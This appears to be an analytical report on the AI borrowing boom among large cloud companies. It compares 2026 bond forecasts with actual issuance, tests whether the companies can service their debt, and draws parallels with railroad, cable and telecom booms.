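Papai published his assumptions, so his estimate can be recalculated. He expected capital expenditure of about $930 billion, with 37.5% of it financed by debt, because he thought the hyperscalers would sell fewer shares than in 2026. He assumed they would raise 70% of that debt in dollars, down from about 80%. Chip makers would add $50 billion to $75 billion:

930 × 0.375 × 0.7 ≈ 244, and 244 + 50 to 75 = 294 to 319

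The result is $21 billion to $46 billion short of his $340 billion. His other assumptions give that total only if capital expenditure is about $1.0 trillion to $1.1 trillion, which is close to the Wall Street consensus. He may have used a higher spending figure than the one 华尔街见闻 reported. With Hammond's $1.2 trillion, the same calculation gives $365 billion to $390 billion.

Papai left out structured chip financing, in which a separate company borrows against chips. He thought it could exceed $100 billion but considered the deals too opaque to forecast.

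### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

Most forecasts of the hyperscalers' 2026 borrowing were too low. Brill's company totals add up to $229 billion, but they stop before the sales of late October and November. He writes that Microsoft had sold no debt during the year, although it had borrowed $25 billion a month earlier. The five companies had sold about $300 billion of ordinary bonds by early December, including the autumn sales in dollars, euros and Canadian dollars. Roughly $208 billion of the total was in dollars.

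Bank of America raised its forecast for the hyperscalers' new debt in 2026 from $140 billion to $175 billion around the time of Amazon's March sale, according to a Reuters story by Tracy. The companies borrowed more than $175 billion, even if the forecast covered only dollar bonds. In July, when they had already sold $194 billion, Goldman expected $250 billion for the full year. By early December, the actual total was about 20% higher than that.

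| Forecast for 2026 | Made | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, hyperscalers' new debt | Before March | $140 billion | About $300 billion, or $208 billion in dollars |
| Bank of America, the same | March | $175 billion | As above |
| Morgan Stanley, AI-related debt worldwide | June | Nearly $570 billion | $599 billion by late November |
| Goldman Sachs, hyperscalers' bonds | July | $250 billion | About $300 billion |

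Morgan Stanley's forecast of $570 billion came closest to the $599 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same debt. Quartz (2026) reports that the bank expected the pace to pick up in the second half of the year, but its forecast required almost no acceleration. The bank had counted $236 billion by May 31, or $47 billion a month, according to The Standard's *Global AI debt issuance to top 500 billion in 2026* (2026). Reaching $570 billion required $48 billion a month for the rest of the year.

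Barclays's forecast for the corporate bond market as a whole was probably too low. It predicted $2.46 trillion of US corporate bond sales in 2026, up from $2.2 trillion in 2025, BTW Media reported. Brill cites industry data showing $1.9 trillion by the end of August, almost 30% more than a year earlier. If companies sell only as much in the last four months as they did in the same months of 2025, the year's total will be about $2.6 trillion.

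Papai's forecast for the last quarter was much too low. He expected a few data-center deals and just one more senior bond from a hyperscaler. He recommended AI bonds for a short-term gain. Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet then sold bonds within about a week.

Much of the error came from underestimating spending. Bernstein's *2026 Outlook* put the consensus forecast for the five companies' spending at just over $500 billion in 2026 and about $600 billion in 2027. Both numbers were far out of date within a year. A December article in Fortune (2025) on Bank of America's research reported that capital expenditure was expected to reach $632 billion by 2029, an amount the companies passed in 2026.

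Debt funded 27% of the hyperscalers' spending in 2025. The same share of $500 billion is $135 billion, very close to Bank of America's first borrowing forecast, though the bank may not have calculated it that way. At the $800 billion of spending now expected, a 27% share would be $216 billion. Borrowing of $300 billion is $84 billion more than that, because it is 37.5% of spending. The hyperscalers' reliance on bonds in 2026 was therefore already above the 35% peak that Goldman expected in 2027.

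### Forecasters that also sell the bonds

Goldman, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America earn fees for arranging bond sales. Amazon paid a fee of 0.23% in March, and at that rate $400 billion of bonds would bring banks about $920 million. John Servidea of JPMorgan, which led Amazon's March sale, told Tracy that "a realistic expectation would be that at some point there's more".

The fees give banks more reason to present heavy borrowing as manageable than to exaggerate how much is coming, because a very high forecast can make investors wait for better prices and make the next sale harder. Most forecasts for 2026 were too low, so they show no sign of exaggeration. Lynam's repeated assurance that she isn't worried about the companies' access to capital deserves more caution, because Goldman's clients include both the companies that borrow and the investors it wants to lend to them.

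### What could move the 2027 figure

The $400 billion forecast will be too high if the companies can't build as fast as they plan. Hammond's team lists shortages of electricity, workers and memory chips as possible limits, along with restrictions on data-center construction. It expects spending growth to slow from about 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028. Delays would postpone much of the borrowing. Faster sales growth would reduce the total amount the companies need to borrow, and cloud revenue at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle was growing by 48% a year in the second quarter.

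Bond investors could also refuse to buy that much. Lynam estimated in August that the hyperscalers could add about $2 trillion of debt and keep investment-grade ratings, but that the US investment-grade market could absorb only about $510 billion more. That $510 billion would bring each company level with the largest US banks, none of which has more than $175 billion of bonds in the main index. The hyperscalers have since sold about $75 billion of ordinary dollar bonds. If they sell 70% of the $400 billion in dollars, or $280 billion, the market will have room for about $155 billion more at the end of 2027.

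Some of Goldman's clients think even $510 billion is on the high side because they already own many technology shares. Long bonds are a particular problem. Zach Ablon, who runs the bank's credit sales desk, said about 15 insurers each ordered $50 million or more of the 30-year bonds in some large AI deals early in the year, but about half as many did by the end of the second quarter. Companies that can't find enough buyers for their bonds can turn to private funds, which Lynam says have $4.5 trillion available to invest. Hyperscaler bond sales would then fall short of the forecast, but total AI debt might not change.

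The forecast will be too low if spending plans keep rising, as they did throughout 2026. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) already gives a higher spending figure than Goldman, though it covers six companies. If the five hyperscalers spend $1.2 trillion and borrow the same share of that as in 2026, they will sell $450 billion of bonds. A weak stock market could raise the total further, because companies are less willing to sell shares at low prices. The Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, fell 10.4% in one week of November, its worst since March 2020.

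## Why investors disagree about whether the borrowing can last

Investors mostly use the same published figures on AI debt, but they disagree about how much money AI will make before the debt is due and whether Microsoft or Oracle better represents the risk.

After the October selloff, Ed Yardeni, among the most persistent optimists, welcomed the higher rates that lenders were charging CoreWeave and Oracle and predicted that they would "deflate the AI bubble without bursting it" (Yardeni 2026, *US MARKET CALL*). Rod Dubitsky, who writes a newsletter on credit risk, took nearly the opposite view of Oracle on November 19. He called its balance sheet "constructed to fail" and wrote that the bond investor Jeffrey Gundlach held a similar opinion of its rating (Dubitsky 2026, *AI Patient Zero*).

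Moody's takes a middle position. On November 30 it forecast that demand for AI computing would hold up in 2027, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元* (2026). Moody's also warned that borrowing costs could rise if the companies' cash flow kept lagging behind their investment.

### Can the companies pay?

At 6%, the interest on AFP's $500 billion comes to

500 × 0.06 = $30 billion a year

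The five hyperscalers take in about $724 billion of operating cash a year. They could pay a year's interest on all the borrowing, including the part other companies owe, with 4% of that cash. The next table shows the same calculation for each hyperscaler, counting only the ordinary bonds it sold in 2026. Earnings are the latest quarter's multiplied by four, and the measure of earnings depends on what each company reports.

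| Company | Bonds sold in 2026 ($ billion) | Interest at 6% ($ billion) | Yearly earnings ($ billion) | Interest as a share of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 98 | 5.9 | 83 (profit) | 7% |
| Alphabet | 92 | 5.5 | 162 (operating profit) | 3% |
| Meta | 50 | 3.0 | 131 (operating cash) | 2% |
| Microsoft | 25 | 1.5 | 146 (profit) | 1% |
| Oracle | 35 | 2.1 | 19 (profit) | 11% |

Including older debt changes the result most for Oracle. Dubitsky puts its total debt at $135 billion, which would cost $8.1 billion a year at 6% interest. That is more than 40% of Oracle's $19 billion profit, although the company has already deducted much of this interest when calculating that profit.

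Moody's figures lead to a similar conclusion for the group. Moody's put the five hyperscalers' debt at about $770 billion in mid-2026, after its own adjustments. Interest at 6% would be $46 billion a year. Together with CoreWeave, the five had $644 billion of cash flow left after dividends in the twelve months to June. According to *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026), JPMorgan also argued in June that the hyperscalers were profitable and that debt markets were holding up.

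Pessimists reply that the borrowing has only begun. Moody's expects the six companies to spend $800 billion in 2026, or $156 billion more than that cash flow, and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Menzie Chinn, an economist who writes for Econbrowser, asked on October 20 whether borrowing could exceed cash flow by as much as the spending planned to 2030 requires. If technology companies borrowed $500 billion a year for five years and repaid none of it, they would owe $2.5 trillion and pay $150 billion a year in interest, about a fifth of the hyperscalers' present operating cash. If that operating cash grew by 20% a year, it would double in four years, and the interest would fall to about a tenth of it. The companies can afford the debt today, but whether they can continue to afford it depends on how fast their operating cash grows.

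S&P has set a limit on how much each company can owe before the agency considers lowering its rating. It measures debt and similar commitments against EBITDA, which is yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Microsoft can owe about one year's EBITDA before it endangers its AAA rating, while Oracle can owe 4.5 times its EBITDA before it risks falling to junk (Nangle, 2026, *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*). In September Alphabet was furthest below its limit. Amazon appeared likely to pass its limit in 2027 unless earnings rose faster or spending slowed, but S&P's committees don't apply the limits mechanically.

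Dubitsky calculates that Oracle already owes 9.3 times its EBITDA. He seems to add about $300 billion of leases and equipment contracts to the $135 billion of debt, then divide the $435 billion total by an EBITDA of about $47 billion. The debt alone is 2.9 times EBITDA. His method compares rent on future data centers with earnings from existing ones, so it overstates Oracle's burden if the new data centers will have paying customers when the rent starts. If they won't, his figure is about right.

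The worry about Meta is that it will run cash deficits for several years. S&P forecasts negative free cash flow of $22 billion in 2026, $71 billion in 2027 and $39 billion in 2028 (Estrada, 2026, *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks*). Borrowing the whole $132 billion at 6% would add $7.9 billion a year to Meta's interest, which is a small sum for the company unless the deficits continue after 2028.

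### Will AI earn enough?

The optimists' best evidence comes from cloud computing. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The profit figure somewhat overstates how profitable the business is, because depreciation on the newest equipment has barely started.

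A rough calculation shows how much the investment has to earn. Suppose a company spends $100 billion, three quarters of it on chips that last five years and the rest on buildings that last twenty. To recover its money and pay 6% on it, the company needs about

75/5 + 25/20 + 100 × 0.06 ≈ $22 billion a year

after paying for electricity and staff. Amazon bought $115.9 billion of equipment in the twelve months to September 2025, so by this measure it needed about $26 billion a year more in operating cash. Its operating cash rose by $37.6 billion over the next twelve months. Amazon's shops and advertising produced some of that increase, and some of the equipment was for warehouses, but the result still favors the optimists. The test is getting harder, however. Amazon's purchases of $210.7 billion in the year to September 2026 call for another $47 billion.

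Contracted orders suggest that growth will continue. Alphabet had a backlog of $567.7 billion at the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is about four and a half years of Google Cloud revenue at its latest pace. The backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

The value of a backlog depends on the customers who placed the orders, and a few AI developers account for much of the total. *The OpenAI Bubble*, by the technology critic Ed Zitron, attributes $748 billion of the orders at Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to OpenAI. S&P estimated in July that OpenAI accounted for around half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog, according to *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026). Dubitsky put the share slightly lower in November, at 45% of $664 billion.

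OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November, roughly unchanged in two months, Fortune reported in December, though OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". If payments for the $748 billion of orders it has placed were spread over six years, they would average $125 billion a year, two and a half times its revenue. Growth of 50% a year would bring revenue to that level in a little over two years, but OpenAI also has to pay its staff and cover other costs. Until its revenue covers all of these, it needs investors' money, and Estrada reports that it had cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

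Anthropic is in better financial shape. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's filing for a stock market listing showed positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion in cash on hand. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and notes that its growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the commitments at $441 billion, presumably because it counts fewer contracts. On either figure, Anthropic's cash covers less than a third of these commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

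Optimists can answer that if one AI developer fails, a cloud company will find another tenant, since computing power is scarce. Moody's forecast for 2027 supports this. The argument is weakest for OpenAI, whose own demand may cause much of the scarcity. Zitron estimates that OpenAI accounts for more than half of the world's spending on AI computing. His estimate is rough, but even if the true share is a quarter, OpenAI's failure would put a lot of capacity on the market at once.

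Meta has no large cloud business, so it depends on AI to improve its advertising and create new products. S&P said it was "unclear when these revenue streams will generate material contributions that exceed their rising costs". A Meta spokesperson replied that AI was already increasing user engagement and producing better returns for businesses.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the borrowing can last, because the companies don't publish what they earn on AI. Nangle reports that even S&P, whose analysts usually see confidential information, has to assume that the investments will work out. Its ratings therefore aren't independent evidence that they will.

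### Do the assets last as long as the debt?

Companies usually spread the cost of servers over five or six years, but Alphabet and Meta have sold 40-year bonds. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for 30 years to buy chips that last five years, and borrows the same amount again each time it replaces them. After 25 years it has bought six sets of chips and owes $60 billion, but only one set still works. To replace the chips without borrowing more, it would have to set aside $2 billion a year of the income from them.

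Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips but account for less of the spending. Microsoft spent about three quarters of its latest quarterly capital expenditure on short-lived equipment. If a company split $100 billion the same way, after five years it would have buildings with a book value of about $19 billion and chips worth very little. Moody's expects power shortages to make data centers slower and more expensive to build, so a site with a large electricity connection could hold its value better than the book value suggests.

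The mismatch between long-term bonds and shorter-lived chips is less of a concern for holders of a hyperscaler's ordinary bonds. Holders of Alphabet's bonds have a claim on the whole company, including a search business that brought in $63 billion in the third quarter, so repayment doesn't depend on any particular chip. If Alphabet had instead used five-year debt to match its chips, it would have to find new lenders in 2031, perhaps when investors were disappointed with AI.

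The objection is much stronger against loans secured by chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) warns that a new chip design can quickly make an older fleet uncompetitive, and that lenders shouldn't treat chips like a toll road or a long-lived building. Lenders can reduce this risk by making the borrower repay most of the loan within a few years. But they then rely on rent during those years, and if a customer stops paying, it will likely be when used chips are cheap.

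### Could the companies stop?

A hyperscaler worried about its debt could build less, a choice few companies in financial trouble have. Alphabet expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026, and its operations generate about $180 billion of cash a year. If it halved that spending, it would have about $80 billion a year left before dividends, enough to repay in 14 months all the bonds it sold in 2026.

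While borrowing, Alphabet has also been signing contracts that limit how fast it could stop spending. Rijo found $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in Alphabet's September accounts, up from the $707.0 billion that Cape Fear Advisors had counted three months earlier. Alphabet's guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment nearly doubled over the same period, to $98.5 billion. If the purchases fell evenly over six years, they would cost $154 billion a year. Some of that is for electricity and video rights, which Alphabet already deducts when it calculates operating cash, so the burden on its $180 billion of operating cash is smaller than it appears.

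It also has to build enough data centers to deliver the $567.7 billion of orders. A company that cuts back alone may lose customers to its competitors. At the end of October, after a sharp fall in technology shares, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all kept to large spending plans, and Microsoft said its spending would accelerate, according to *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026).

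Yardeni thinks outside limits will help restrain AI spending. He doubted in October that expensive credit would slow it much, because shortages of labor and materials and local opposition had already slowed construction. Ma quotes him calling such constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom", since scarce capital should go to better projects. On November 17, Yardeni (2026) wrote in *The AI Trade Is Dead, Long Live The AI Trade!* that financial, physical and political constraints were now all in effect. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, told clients that a slower build-out would also reduce inflation and relieve some of the pressure on long-term interest rates.

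In the AFP article carried by Hürriyet Daily News, Mark Malek of Siebert Financial also warned that even a moderate slowdown or delays to some projects could set off a shock in financial markets. One reason, according to a BIS report quoted by Fortune (2026), is that many of the hyperscalers' suppliers "could struggle to replace lost revenue and service their debt" if the hyperscalers spend less.

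Yardeni and Malek can both be right, because they have different lenders in mind. When Microsoft cancels a data center, its bondholders become safer, but the developer that was going to build it and the neocloud that hoped to rent it out lose income they need to repay their own debts. Yardeni expects the largest companies, with government help, to rescue smaller ones that fail. Such rescues would protect the smaller companies' lenders but shift the losses to the hyperscalers, making them riskier than their own debt suggests.

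### Railroads, cable and telecommunications

AFP also reported that, after adjusting for inflation, the AI sector would borrow more in 2026 than American railroads did in their 19th-century boom. It gave no totals, but the claim is plausible because the railroads owed somewhat under $2 billion in bonds in 1873, or about $50 billion in today's money.

However, adjusting for inflation doesn't account for the growth of the economy. Relative to national output, the railroads borrowed far more. Their $2 billion was roughly a fifth of a year's output, while the Fed's estimate of outstanding AI debt, $1.1 trillion, is about 3.4%.

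Many of those railroads were new companies that laid track before they had much traffic, and they needed more loans to finish. When loans became scarce in the Panic of 1873, about a quarter of them went bankrupt. Brian Judge, writing for interest.co.nz in August 2026, cites this as evidence that a technology can change the world and still ruin the people who financed it. Bankrupt railroads generally kept running, and their bondholders often received new securities worth less than the old ones, so Judge overstates the losses when he writes that the boom "wiped out" creditors. His main point still applies to AI, because borrowers must repay their debt on fixed dates even though their AI revenue is uncertain.

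AFP also compares today's borrowers with the cable operators, though it overstates their role by saying they built "the entire internet", since telephone companies and new carriers laid most of the long-distance fiber. Cable operators borrowed heavily to upgrade their local networks, often with junk ratings, but they collected monthly payments from millions of households, and most operators had little local competition. Comcast repaid its lenders, but Adelphia went bankrupt in 2002 after a fraud, and Charter in 2009 because it owed too much. Oracle and CoreWeave owe as much relative to their earnings as many cable operators did, but depend on a handful of customers.

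The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s is a closer parallel, and the Fed uses it as its point of comparison. According to the Richmond Fed, the sector was an even larger part of the economy than the dot-com companies were. US investment in communications equipment roughly doubled between 1996 and 2000, and by the end of the boom telecommunications companies were selling close to half of all new junk bonds. Many were young carriers that borrowed against business plans before they had customers. Too many of them built networks along the same routes, prices collapsed, and lenders lost heavily.

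Most AI debt comes from much stronger companies than the telecom firms that borrowed to lay fiber. Much of that fiber lay unused in 2001, while AI companies in 2026 are so far short of chips and power. But apparent financial strength doesn't guarantee repayment. WorldCom had an investment-grade rating until about ten weeks before it went bankrupt in July 2002, and its bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar. Accounting fraud had hidden WorldCom's condition, and nothing comparable has come to light at the hyperscalers. PIMCO concludes that lenders should examine the risk of overinvestment while balance sheets are still strong.

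One disadvantage for AI lenders, compared with those who financed railroads and fiber networks, is that chips become outdated quickly. Track and fiber lasted for decades, so a buyer who got them cheaply after a bankruptcy could still earn money from them. A failed neocloud's chips may be two generations old by the time a court has dealt with its bankruptcy.

According to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026), the BIS found in June that the canal, railroad and internet booms all ended in a fall in investment and a recession. That is a reason to expect trouble eventually, but it is hard to predict the timing from three famous cases. The BIS chose these booms because they were enormous, so its list leaves out technologies that spread without a crash.

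### Why bondholders can be repaid while shareholders lose

Alphabet's shares fell by almost 19% in October, Kitson reports. On November 2, Alphabet's 4.1% bond due in 2031 was steady at about 95.4 cents on the dollar. The discount is probably mostly due to the rise in Treasury yields since Alphabet sold the bond, and Alphabet still owes the full dollar in 2031.

Shareholders take losses before lenders do. The table shows two imaginary companies whose businesses each lose three quarters of their value. The first is closer to Alphabet and the second to Oracle.

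| $ billion | Large company, little debt | Smaller company, more debt |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the business before | 2,000 | 400 |
| Debt | 100 | 135 |
| Value of the business after | 500 | 100 |
| Shareholders lose | 1,500 of 1,900 | All 265 |
| Lenders lose | Nothing | 35 |

The first company's shareholders have lost nearly 80% of their money, but its lenders are still safe. The same happened after 2000 at AT&T, which had borrowed heavily to buy cable networks. Its shares lost well over half their value, but it sold businesses and repaid its bondholders.

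Investors therefore disagree partly because they are answering different questions. An investor can expect AI shares to fall by half and still lend to Microsoft. In late October, Yardeni wrote in *Is AI Useless?* (2026) that lenders were treating the dominant technology companies almost like governments while demanding much more from weaker ones. That describes Microsoft well, but it overstated lenders' confidence in Meta, which paid 2.2 percentage points over Treasuries on its 30-year bonds the following week.

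Lenders also have more reason than shareholders to prefer caution, because they gain little if AI succeeds. In late October, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, according to Ma. That would cover more than two thirds of the deficits S&P expects through 2028. The sale would benefit lenders because Meta could borrow less, but it would dilute existing shareholders.
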